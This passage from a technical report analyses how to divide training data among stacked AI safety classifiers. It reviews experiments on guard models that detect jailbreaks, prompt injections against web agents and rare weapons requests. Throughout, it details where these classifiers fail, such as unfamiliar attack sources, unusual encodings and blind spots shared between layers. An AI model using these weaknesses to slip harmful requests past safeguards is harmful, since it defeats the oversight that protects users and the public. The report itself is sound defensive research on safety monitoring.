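The second, third and fourth rows use the same 450 harmful requests and equally large training sets, yet the share of indirect requests caught ranges from 42% to 98%. In the third row, only harmful examples were worded indirectly, so the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding indirectly worded harmless prompts largely corrected this.

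Splitting the training data by source could create the same problem. Suppose that indirect harmful requests come mainly from paid attackers and indirect harmless ones from user logs. If a developer gave each classifier one source, one classifier's data would contain indirect wording under only one label. Separately sourced training data therefore need both harmful and harmless examples of each style for every classifier.

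Losing a source can do less damage than this. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), on guardrails for AI agents, compares training sets made from different sources and finds differences of only one or two points on its own benchmarks, although the combined set was consistently best. The loss presumably depends on how much the remaining data overlaps with the missing source.

More data can also make a classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues left out examples from automated attacks when they trained their second set of classifiers, because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden topics and made the labels noisier. Chen and colleagues got 85.9% accuracy when they kept only the examples on which two labeling models agreed, compared with 84.3% and 84.8% when they used either model alone. Halving the training data may hurt a classifier less than poor labels do.

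### Strict thresholds and unfamiliar sources

Most of these curves measure F1, accuracy or ranking error rather than the miss rate at a low false-alarm rate, which is the measure needed for a veto stack. If scores are normally distributed, as the earlier theory assumed, a classifier that misses 5% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate misses 18.9% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If splitting the training data raises the miss rate at the 1% false-alarm rate by one point, to 6%, it raises the miss rate at the 0.1% false-alarm rate by 2.5 points, to 21.4%. The ranking error rises only from 0.0025 to 0.0030.

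A classifier with a lower ranking error can still catch fewer harmful requests at a low false-positive rate. Karne found that on indirect harmful requests, WildGuard, another open guard, had a ranking error of 0.04, compared with 0.14 for gpt-oss-safeguard. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard caught 54% of the harmful requests and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 59%.

A flat curve may also mean only that the test is easy. Wu and Wei found that probes were already close to perfect with 32 labels on some public safety datasets, and that in many of these the words alone were enough to predict the label. Other datasets had too few labels for the curve to level off. So they built their own from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label.

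A change in training data can improve a classifier on a familiar source and worsen it on unfamiliar ones. In the last row of Karne's table, adding 1,350 harmless prompts slightly raised the share of indirect requests caught, from 89% to 91%. On the 24 unseen benchmarks, the catch rate fell from 55% to 44%, which erased the entire gain from fine-tuning. The added prompts were indirect and close to harmful subjects, much like the persuasive attacks in some of those benchmarks, and the classifier learned to treat that style as harmless.

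Checking for such losses requires a source-disjoint test, which uses datasets that supplied no training or calibration examples. Even a test built from new attacks may be more familiar to the classifier than it looks. Sharma and colleagues collected 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, and their output classifiers did better on these than on the familiar ones. They suggest that the new techniques changed the prompts more than the answers, and that some made the model's answers worse and more suspicious-looking. A source-disjoint test of a classifier that reads outputs therefore needs unfamiliar answers as well as unfamiliar prompts.

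## Rare catastrophic harms: counting the examples left in each partition

Dividing the training data can lower a stack's overall miss rate while letting through more of the most dangerous requests. Suppose that requests for help with biological or chemical weapons make up 0.5% of the harmful test cases, and that each of two layers trained on the full pool misses 20% of them. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are illustrative.) With an error correlation φ of 0.6, 13.6% of these requests get past both layers. If halving the pool raises each layer's miss rate for weapons requests to 30%, φ has to fall to about 0.22 to keep the share that gets past both layers at 13.6%. If φ falls only to 0.45, that share rises to 18.5%.

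A developer who checks only the overall average would not see this increase. In the running example, with thresholds unchanged, splitting the 40,000 labeled exchanges lets 36% more weapons requests through. These extra misses add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall joint miss rate, which still falls from 3.1% to 2.9%.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) finds a similar pattern when comparing models that sort terrorist attacks by type. The gaps between models are largest for the three rarest types, but these make up only 1.7% of the data, so an overall accuracy score would hardly reflect those gaps.

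### How few examples there are

Safety datasets contain far more examples of some harms than of others. *BeaverTails* (2023) sorts question-and-answer pairs into 14 categories of harm, and *SafeSteer* (2025) lists the count for each category in a version with about 330,000 pairs. *SafeVision* (2025) gives counts for a collection of labeled images. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) gives counts for the unpublished training data of a small Russian and English guard model. The last two columns show how many examples of the smallest category each classifier would get, on average, from a random split.

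| Training data | Largest harm category | Smallest harm category | Smallest, split in two | Smallest, split in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Violence: 79,544 | Child abuse: 1,664 | 832 | 416 |
| Images | Sexual content: 324,322 | Self-harm: 250 | 125 | 63 |
| Russian and English text | Cybercrime: 7,621 | Nazi propaganda: 31 | 16 | 8 |

None of these datasets has a separate category for biological or chemical weapons. *BeaverTails* puts all weapons in one category with drugs and other banned substances. That category has 16,724 training examples, and perhaps very few of them concern biological weapons. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a dataset with 15,012 unsafe examples, but its chart of primary harm categories leaves out categories with fewer than 150 examples.

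User logs probably won't supply the missing examples. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) took 68 harmful prompts from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Of these prompts, 46 concerned hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation, and none concerned indiscriminate weapons. The sample is small and not fully random, but it suggests that a developer would have to search very many conversations to find a few genuine prompts about such weapons.

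Few people are qualified to label such examples, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic relied on a list of warning signs from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency's staff had spent a year testing Anthropic's models, and they wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company.

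### What a random split leaves in each layer

Suppose the pool contains *k* examples of one subtype of harm, such as a particular way of disguising a request for a toxin, and the developer assigns each example independently at random to one of *M* layers. The probability that a given layer doesn't receive a particular example is 1 − 1/*M*, so the probability that it receives none of them is (1 − 1/*M*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

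| Examples of the subtype | Two layers: a given layer has none | Four layers: a given layer has none | Four layers: at least one has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 42% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 22% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

If the pool has 50 subtypes with five examples each, each classifier's training data will lack one or two subtypes on average in a two-way split, and about 12 in a four-way split.

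Under a veto rule, the most important factor is whether any layer has enough examples to learn the subtype. Suppose a classifier needs three examples to recognize a subtype and the pool has five. With two layers, one always gets at least three. With four layers, there is a 59% chance that none does, and then the stack fails to learn a subtype that a single classifier would have learned from the full pool.

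### Learning from one or a few examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theory of how classifiers learn rare kinds of example. It treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare, and assumes that a classifier may be unable to predict accurately on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one member. The main result is a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ<sub>1</sub> × expected number of one-off examples that the classifier gets wrong.

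A one-off example is the only member of its subpopulation in the training data, and τ<sub>1</sub> is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. The classifier can't distinguish an outlier from the first example from a subpopulation that will recur, so the best strategy is to memorize the one-off example.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a classifier that doesn't fit them has an error about seven percentage points above the minimum. Techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely therefore reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of case. A developer who splits a pool in half and applies these techniques more strongly because each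 half has fewer examples could increase that loss.

In the same example, about 17% of new cases come from subpopulations that a classifier trained on all 50,000 examples has never seen. Splitting the data in half raises that share to about 23% for each classifier. But the two halves together still contain every subpopulation in the pool, so if one example is enough to learn a subpopulation, a veto stack misses the same 17% whether the developer divides the data or shares it. If a classifier needs two or more examples, the split is worse, because some subpopulations with enough examples in the pool will have too few in either half.

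A split may also prevent a classifier from combining lessons from different rare examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. Suppose the pool has one example about an obscure toxin and another that uses an unusual code. A random two-way split has a 50% chance of separating them, which would leave neither classifier trained on both.

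It is less clear how well this theory describes real classifiers. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), questions whether theoretical results of this kind apply to more typical datasets. In Oblakov and colleagues' results, categories with more training examples didn't consistently have lower miss rates. Their guard missed 4.5% of harmful requests about fascism, for which the matching category had only 31 training examples, and 10.9% of those about cybercrime, which had 7,621. It missed none of the requests about extremism, which had no matching training category.

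These miss rates are rough, since each is based on 110 harmful requests. The guard's false-alarm rates also differ between categories. It missed only 1.8% of harmful requests about weapons but flagged 24.5% of the harmless ones. The training counts are incomplete because about four-fifths of the unsafe examples have no category label, and some of those may concern fascism or extremism. Still, the results suggest that a classifier can learn much about a rare harm from examples of related ones.

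That kind of transfer didn't happen for an unfamiliar encoding. In an earlier version of their training data, Oblakov and colleagues removed the examples typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, and the miss rate on such requests rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. A split is therefore most likely to hurt where a subtype resembles nothing else in the data. A developer could look for such subtypes by leaving each one out of training and measuring how many of its cases the classifier still catches.

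Other results by category are harder to interpret. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation on one social media platform, and suggests that developers give some risks too little attention, but some categories may simply be harder to detect. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) reports F1 scores for weapons of mass destruction ranging from 0.36 to 0.97 among ten guards. Its test penalizes a guard for flagging examples of a neighboring harm, so a guard with a low score may catch both kinds of harm but fail to tell them apart.

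### Generated examples and shared gaps

Developers can reduce the imbalance by using fewer examples of common harms, as *DT-Guard* (2026) does. To add examples of rare harms, they can generate them with a language model. *SafetyPairs* (2025) started with only 2 to 32 images per class and generated harmless counterparts of the harmful ones. Simple classifiers trained with these counterparts did better on new images.

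Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each fit one category of harm. Adding this data raised their classifier's recall from 46% to 95% but lowered its precision from 91% to 76%. The same language models had generated the validation set, which may have exaggerated the gain. However, the finished classifier, which merges the weights of several versions, had an F1 of 88.7% on that set and 91.3% on a test set from different language models. Its performance therefore didn't depend on being tested on text from the same models.

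A single generator can still leave the same gaps in every layer's training data. Sharma and colleagues trained both their input classifier and their output classifier on synthetic data generated from the same constitution. If the constitution omits a route to a weapon, or the generator produces no examples of it, both classifiers lack those examples, however the developer divides the data. Using a different generator for each layer might prevent this, although two language models trained on similar text could omit the same things.

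Anthropic found a gap of this kind after deploying its nuclear classifier. The classifier raised no false alarms in a test on synthetic prompts, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Staff could find these errors because the conversations were flagged. If the synthetic data also lacked some kind of harmful conversation, any that the classifier missed as a result would be much harder to notice.

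Labels from a larger model aren't necessarily better, either. Oblakov and colleagues considered training their 0.6-billion-parameter guard on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, but rejected the idea because the larger model did worse on the cases that were difficult for the guard. On text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, the larger model flagged 83% of harmless requests, compared with 25% for the guard.

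### Sharing the rare examples and dividing the rest

A developer can give every classifier all the rare examples and divide only the common ones. If 200 of the 40,000 exchanges concern biological or chemical weapons, each of two classifiers gets those 200 and half of the other 39,800, or 20,100 in total. Each training set is then only 0.5% larger than it would be under an even split.

When one class is much rarer than the other, researchers have long put all the rare-class examples in every training set and spread the common ones across the sets. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes an earlier method that typically does this. One of the designs in *Ratio law* (2024) never uses a common example in more than one set. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) reports that EasyEnsemble, which draws a random sample of common examples for each set, scores higher than many other methods.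 According to *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (2026), ensembles built from resampled data generally do better on rare classes than models trained on a single resampled dataset.

*A replica analysis of under-bagging* (Takahashi, 2024) explains part of the gain for linear classifiers. An ensemble of this kind improves as the common class grows, even if the number of rare examples stays fixed, and especially if that number is small. A single classifier trained on one balanced sample hardly improves, because balancing the sample discards most of the common examples. That advantage matters less to a developer who can train a classifier on the whole pool. Like the earlier experiments with committees, these results don't measure joint misses.

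In the weapons example, sharing the rare examples could help a veto stack if it keeps each layer's miss rate at 20%. If training on different common examples then lowers φ from 0.6 to 0.5, the joint miss rate falls from 13.6% to 12.0%. But with fewer harmless examples, each classifier may need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. If this raises each layer's miss rate to 23%, the joint miss rate is 14.1%, which is worse than the 13.6% from sharing everything. Sharing the harmless examples closest to the rare harms, such as ordinary questions about toxicology, is therefore probably worthwhile too.

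If an expert mislabels one of a subtype's five examples, every layer trained on those examples learns from the same error. Because there are so few examples, having a second expert check the labels is likely to help more than it would for common harms.

Another option is to divide the rare examples by subtype, so that all five examples of one subtype go to the same layer. Whether this beats a random split depends on how quickly a classifier learns. The table compares two possibilities, assuming the layers' misses are otherwise independent.

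| | First examples help most | Several examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate with no examples | 90% | 90% |
| Miss rate with two examples | 50% | 85% |
| Miss rate with three examples | 50% | 80% |
| Miss rate with five examples | 40% | 30% |
| Joint miss rate, examples split two and three | 25% | 68% |
| Joint miss rate, all five in one layer | 36% | 27% |

If each additional example reduces the miss rate by the same factor, the two arrangements give the same joint miss rate. Dividing the examples by subtype also requires the developer to know the subtypes in advance. Like routing by topic, it leaves the stack dependent on a single layer for each subtype.

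### Testing for very rare joint misses

Testing needs harmful examples from the same scarce supply. To show with 95% confidence that a joint miss rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent harmful cases with no joint miss. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no joint miss in *n* cases would be 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% at *n* = 2,995. One joint miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. Even a stack with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of having no joint miss in 2,995 cases.

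Existing test sets for weapons are smaller. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) includes 200 prompts, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The test set of *BingoGuard* (2025) has 139 cases about weapons of any kind. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has two sets with 1,000 prompts each on indiscriminate weapons. For each number of independent cases, the table shows the highest joint miss rate that would remain plausible, at 95% confidence, if a stack had no joint misses.

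| Harmful cases | Highest plausible joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 139 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

These limits are too optimistic if the cases resemble one another. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes 2,290 prompts on indiscriminate weapons, made by inserting 110 handwritten phrases into templates. If the prompts were all independent and a test found no joint misses, the upper limit on the joint miss rate would be 0.13%. But a classifier that fails to recognize a phrase may miss it in every template. If only the 110 phrases count as independent, the limit is 2.7%.

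In testing, Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right on 96.2% of prompts overall. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. These figures imply about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones. With only 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly have been nearly 4%. Even if a second layer had caught every harmful prompt that the classifier missed, the test could only have shown that the two layers' joint miss rate was below about 1.4%.

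Generating more test cases doesn't fully solve the shortage, because the new cases may have the same gaps as the training data. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used material based on the NNSA's list both to train its classifier and to test it. A warning sign missing from the list could therefore be missing from both the training and test data.

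Choosing between shared and divided data may take fewer test cases than proving that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%. In the weapons example, the two arrangements have joint miss rates of 13.6% and 18.5%. Testing each on about 900 separate weapons cases would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both stacks on the same cases should reduce the number further.

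## Experiments with guard classifiers trained on different datasets

Hassan, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, ran the experiment that comes closest to dividing training data between safety classifiers. They fine-tuned nine copies of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 86-million-parameter prompt classifier, each on a different public dataset of malicious and harmless prompts. The malicious prompts include openly harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model is only supposed to read. Their system, BAGEL, averages the scores of several copies and compares the mean with a threshold. Although the paper's title refers to bagging, BAGEL is closer to separate sourcing because each copy was trained on a different dataset.

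Two versions of the paper report very different results, mainly because they test BAGEL on different kinds of data.

### BAGEL on familiar datasets

In the first version, the nine datasets each contained between 1,042 and 464,000 prompts. Hassan and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for fine-tuning, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. For each new prompt, a small model called a router predicted which dataset the prompt most resembled and selected the ensemble member trained on it. BAGEL then added four other randomly chosen members and averaged the five scores.

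On the test portions of all nine datasets, BAGEL missed 9.5% of malicious prompts and flagged 6.6% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma, a Google guard with 2 billion parameters, missed 62.4% and flagged 3.8%. Hassan and colleagues concluded that ensembles of small fine-tuned classifiers can match or beat guards with billions of parameters.

The comparison favored BAGEL because every test prompt came from a dataset that one of its members was trained on. The datasets were also easy to tell apart. The router used only surface features, such as a prompt's length and its share of capital letters. It still identified the right dataset 81% of the time, compared with about 55% for always guessing the largest dataset. A classifier can do well on such data partly by learning what malicious prompts in one dataset look like.

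### BAGEL on unfamiliar sources

The revised version tests on 4,243 malicious and 1,097 harmless prompts from datasets that none of the members had trained on. The table compares the results for five-member ensembles. The first version's balanced accuracies are calculated from its published error rates.

| | First version, familiar datasets | Revision, source-disjoint test |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL's miss rate | 9.5% | 34.2% |
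| BAGEL's false-alarm rate | 6.6% | 30.7% |
| BAGEL's F1 | 0.92 | 0.757 |
| BAGEL's balanced accuracy | 0.92 | 0.675 |
| ShieldGemma's balanced accuracy | 0.67 | 0.751 |

F1 depends on the numbers of catches, misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms).

In the revised test, BAGEL caught about 2,792 malicious prompts, missed 1,451 and raised 337 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.757. A classifier that flagged every prompt would catch all 4,243 malicious prompts and raise 1,097 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.886. It would score higher than BAGEL without distinguishing malicious prompts from benign ones, because 79% of the test prompts are malicious.

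Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious prompts that a classifier flags and the share of harmless prompts that it lets through. A classifier that flags everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing, so balanced accuracy is a better measure here than F1. BAGEL's balanced accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.675, much of the way to chance. The fall in F1 looks smaller because the revision's test has a larger share of malicious prompts. The first version's figures imply that only a little over half of its test prompts were malicious. With the first version's mix of prompts, the revision's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.68.

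The method also changed, and the revision's main results come from members chosen at random, without the router. But F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.764 between the versions even when all nine members were averaged, which requires no selection. The change in selection therefore can't explain most of the fall, although other changes may have contributed.

The first version's high scores show that the members could recognize more prompts from the datasets they were trained on. They don't support the broader claim about small ensembles and large guards, since ShieldGemma did better on unfamiliar sources. Even the revised figures may be too favorable, because two of the test sources may overlap with the training data, as Hassan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

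### Why unfamiliar sources are difficult

A single classifier trained on pooled data can have a similar drop in performance, so BAGEL's results don't show that dividing the data caused it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one 0.4% of the time. This error rate rose to 8.8% when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. Across four language models, the increase ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

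Fomin also used two of the datasets in the first version of BAGEL. A probe was 94.5% and 95.8% accurate on them when it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset, but 69.1% and 77.8% accurate when it hadn't. Earlier studies mostly tested probes on other prompts from the datasets they had trained on and found near-perfect accuracy, according to *False Sense of Security* (2025).

Fomin's explanation is that probes partly learn to recognize datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to know the label. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy on left-out datasets by only 0.7 points. This is another reason for each separate source to supply both harmful and harmless examples.

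Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) show more clearly what a guard learns from each dataset. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter backbone separately on three safety datasets and tested each guard on all three. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
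|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each dataset's test, the guard trained on that dataset did best, and the other two scored 6 to 15 points lower. The losses were similar for small classifiers. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier with 86 million parameters, the same size as BAGEL's members. In the scores that Islam and colleagues list, it averaged 80.7 on the dataset it was trained on and 71.0 on the other two, compared with 86.9 and 76.3 for the larger guard.

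These scores suggest that guards trained on different sources make somewhat different errors, but F1 doesn't show how often they miss the same prompts.

If the training sources differ too much, a classifier can be useless or even harmful outside its own field. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors trained only on violations of professional and regulatory rules. On seven safety datasets, they ranked a harmful example above a harmless one just 55% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on the safety data got the order right only about 30% of the time on legal and financial violations, which is worse than guessing. Including such a detector in an average would pull the combined score in the wrong direction.

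### What the extra members add

On the source-disjoint test, BAGEL's F1 was 0.710 with one randomly chosen member, 0.757 with five and 0.764 with all nine. Most of the gain came from the first few members, as in the older experiments with committees. Some of the gain may come from flagging more prompts, which can raise F1 on this test even if the system is no better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones.

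Averaging also seems a poor fit for members with such different training. Suppose, for illustration, that only one of five members detects an attack and scores it 0.95, while the others score it 0.2. The mean is 0.35, below the first version's threshold of 0.58, so the attack gets through. A veto, which lets any single member block a prompt, would stop it. If the five are chosen at random from nine, the one member that detects the attack is absent 44% of the time. But a veto would also add up the members' false alarms, and the five-member average already flags 30.7% of harmless prompts.

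The score rises from 0.710 with one member, trained on a single dataset, to 0.764 with all nine. A developer needs to know how the nine members compare with one copy of Prompt Guard 2 trained on all nine datasets, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices test this. The revision compares BAGEL with other types of model trained on the same data, but any difference could come from the type of model. The experiments therefore don't show whether dividing the data helped or hurt. Because all nine members have the same backbone, the experiments also can't show how far their errors would diverge if their backbones differed.

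Pooling the datasets might not have helped much either. *GuardReasoner* reports that a guard trained on a mixture of datasets did about as well as one trained on WildGuard's training data alone.

### A comparison with pooled data

In *MoJE*, Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) compared divided data with pooled data, though for much simpler classifiers that only count words. They used four attack datasets totaling 2,690 prompts and about 59,000 harmless prompts. They trained one classifier on each attack dataset, together with all the harmless training prompts. The system follows the veto rule, flagging a prompt if any classifier's score reaches 0.5.

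Two single classifiers trained on all the data serve as a comparison. One uses logistic regression, and the other uses boosted decision trees, which add together the outputs of many small trees. The last column gives F0.5, a version of F1 that puts more weight on avoiding false alarms.

| | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier per attack dataset | 90.4% | 96.6% | 0.953 |
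| Boosted trees, pooled data | 88.0% | 97.1% | 0.951 |
| Logistic regression, pooled data | 89.9% | 91.2% | 0.910 |

Dividing the attacks by source did no visible harm here, but the benefit over boosted trees was tiny. Judging from the percentages, the divided system caught about 13 more of some 530 attacks and raised about three more false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance. Each member was also the better of a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model for its dataset, while the single classifiers weren't selected this way. Because the test prompts came from the training datasets, the result is only weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar attacks.

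Giving every member all the harmless examples probably helped to keep false alarms low.

### Adding a member for a new kind of attack

With both systems, a developer can easily respond to a new attack by training one more classifier and leaving the others unchanged. Hassan and colleagues tested this with WildJailbreak, a dataset of disguised harmful requests. Adding a classifier trained on that dataset raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.92 on 2,000 malicious and 210 harmless prompts when the router chose a single classifier for each prompt.

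Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.95 on this test, so the F1 of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. The system did catch more attacks, though. Because the test has so few harmless prompts, an F1 of 0.70 means that it caught between 54% and 60% of the attacks, and an F1 of 0.92 means between 85% and 94%. How many of the 210 harmless prompts it flagged before or after the improvement can't be determined from F1.

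In Cornacchia and colleagues' system, the original four classifiers caught 7% of the attacks in one new dataset and none in two others. After the researchers added one classifier for each new dataset, the system caught 94%, 60% and 47% of the attacks. The false-alarm rate rose from zero to 8.6% on harmless prompts written to look suspicious, but stayed below 0.1% on ordinary questions.

The improved scores again measure performance on familiar data, because each new member was trained on the dataset in question. The scores before the update better indicate how the stack performs when an attack first appears, and they were very low even though the four members had been trained on four different sources. Training on several sources doesn't necessarily prepare a stack for a new one.

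### Flagging on any vote or on a majority

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injections against web agents, which are AI systems that browse websites on a user's behalf. They combined existing detectors under two rules. Five of the detectors read text and five examined images. The experiment can't isolate the effect of training data, because the detectors also differed in their models and methods. It does show how the verdicts of very different detectors combine.

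| | Text attacks caught | False alarms on text | Image attacks caught | False alarms on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Any detector flags | 30.8% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Majority of detectors flag | 5.9% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

Under the any-flag rule, the text detectors caught only three percentage points more attacks than the best of them alone, while false alarms rose about fifteenfold. The five false-alarm rates add up to 1.71% and the combined rate was 1.70%, so the detectors almost never flagged the same harmless text. The attacks they caught overlapped much more. Together they caught 31% of the attacks, whereas independent detectors with the same individual catch rates would have caught 46%. This pattern is bad for the any-flag rule, which works better when detectors miss different attacks and raise false alarms on the same harmless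 texts.

Much of the overlap arises because some attacks are easy for several detectors and others are hard for all of them. On malicious emails and messages, one detector caught 55% and another 39%. Together the detectors caught 71%, close to the 72% expected if their errors were independent, although there were only 31 such messages. On image captions with explicit malicious instructions, the weaker detectors caught nothing that the best one had missed. No text detector caught any of the hidden web-page elements that contained no explicit instruction.

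The majority rule did badly because two of the five text detectors caught no attacks, so the other three all had to agree for the system to flag one. A developer who combines classifiers by majority therefore has to check that each one works on the attacks in question, whereas under a veto a classifier that never flags anything does no harm.

Liu and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier on one type of attack at a time. When trained on malicious forum posts and issue reports, it caught 90% of new examples of that type and none of any other type. Image classifiers sometimes generalized better to other types of attack, but one flagged 20% of harmless screenshots. A veto stack with one such text classifier for each known type of attack would catch those types but few new ones.

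A smaller experiment shows how easily a test can overstate an ensemble's performance. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of three small networks trained with different sampling methods. The ensemble's F1 was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for one of its members, but the test had only 50 prompts, so a few verdicts could account for the difference. A language model wrote the prompts and may have reproduced publicly known attacks. On 200 prompts from a separate benchmark, the ensemble ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt only 75% of the time.

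False alarms also accumulate when a stack checks many pieces of content. In one part of *WAInjectBench*, each web page contains about seven separate comments or reports. Liu and colleagues calculate that if false alarms are independent, the any-flag combination's false-alarm rate rises from 2.5% per piece to 15.5% per page. A fair comparison should therefore hold fixed the false-alarm rate for whatever the stack actually blocks, whether that is a single prompt, a whole page or a conversation.

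## Experiments on shared pretrained models and correlated errors

Developers usually fine-tune a safety classifier from a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same model start with the same knowledge and gaps, which may remain even if the fine-tuning data differ.

### The covariance that a shared backbone adds

Imagine that a developer repeats the whole process many times, each time with a newly pretrained backbone *B* and two newly drawn fine-tuning sets. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> be the two classifiers' scores for one particular prompt. The law of total covariance splits their covariance into two parts:

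Cov(*f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>) = E[Cov(*f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> | *B*)] + Cov(E[*f*<sub>1</sub> | *B*], E[*f*<sub>2</sub> | *B*]).

The first part is the covariance that remains for a fixed backbone, averaged over backbones. It is zero if the two fine-tuning sets, and the random choices in training, are independent given *B*. In the second part, E[*f* | *B*] is the average score that classifiers fine-tuned from backbone *B* give the prompt. If both classifiers learn in the same way from equally large samples of the same source, this average is the same for both. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

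Cov(*f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>) = Var(E[*f* | *B*]).

Suppose two backbones are equally likely. Classifiers fine-tuned from the first give a harmful prompt written in slang an average score of 0.8, and those fine-tuned from the second give it 0.4. The covariance is then 0.04. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. Dividing the fine-tuning data cannot remove this covariance and could even increase it, because a classifier with fewer examples probably relies more on what its backbone has already learned. A developer who has already chosen a backbone will see the same effect as a bias that both classifiers share.

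The same reasoning applies to misses under a veto. In the earlier example, each layer missed 41% of the hardest tenth of harmful inputs and 1% of the rest, and two layers trained on separate full-size samples both missed 1.7% of harmful inputs. Suppose half of each layer's hard inputs are hard for every backbone, and the other half are hard only because of that layer's backbone. Two layers with different backbones would then both miss 0.9%, and φ would fall from 0.30 to 0.13.

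A second backbone removes the covariance term completely only if the two backbones are independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so the derivation applies again with that text in place of *B*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this point about security standards that treat separate organizations as independent. Two organizations can meet such a standard and still share blind spots if both fine-tune the same base model or train on the same public data.

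### Image classifiers with the same starting point

The older experiments on shared starting points used images. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with networks that started from random weights. They trained both kinds on about 50,000 images from each of several sources, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick sketches.

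Neyshabur and colleagues found that two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights still had similar weights after training. On clip art, their weights were less than a quarter as far apart as those of two networks trained from scratch. Blending the fine-tuned networks' weights in any proportion gave a network that worked about as well as either. Blending the weights of two networks trained from scratch gave a much worse network, even when both had started from the same random weights. The researchers describe the fine-tuned networks as lying in one "basin", a region of possible weights where the error is low throughout.

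When a network fine-tuned on clip art was blended with one fine-tuned on photographs, accuracy rose partway between the two. Networks fine-tuned on separately sourced data therefore also stayed in the same basin, although the paper doesn't report how often such pairs made the same errors.

It does report error counts for networks trained on the same clip art. The table shows the correlations calculated from these counts and the highest correlation possible given each pair's error rates.

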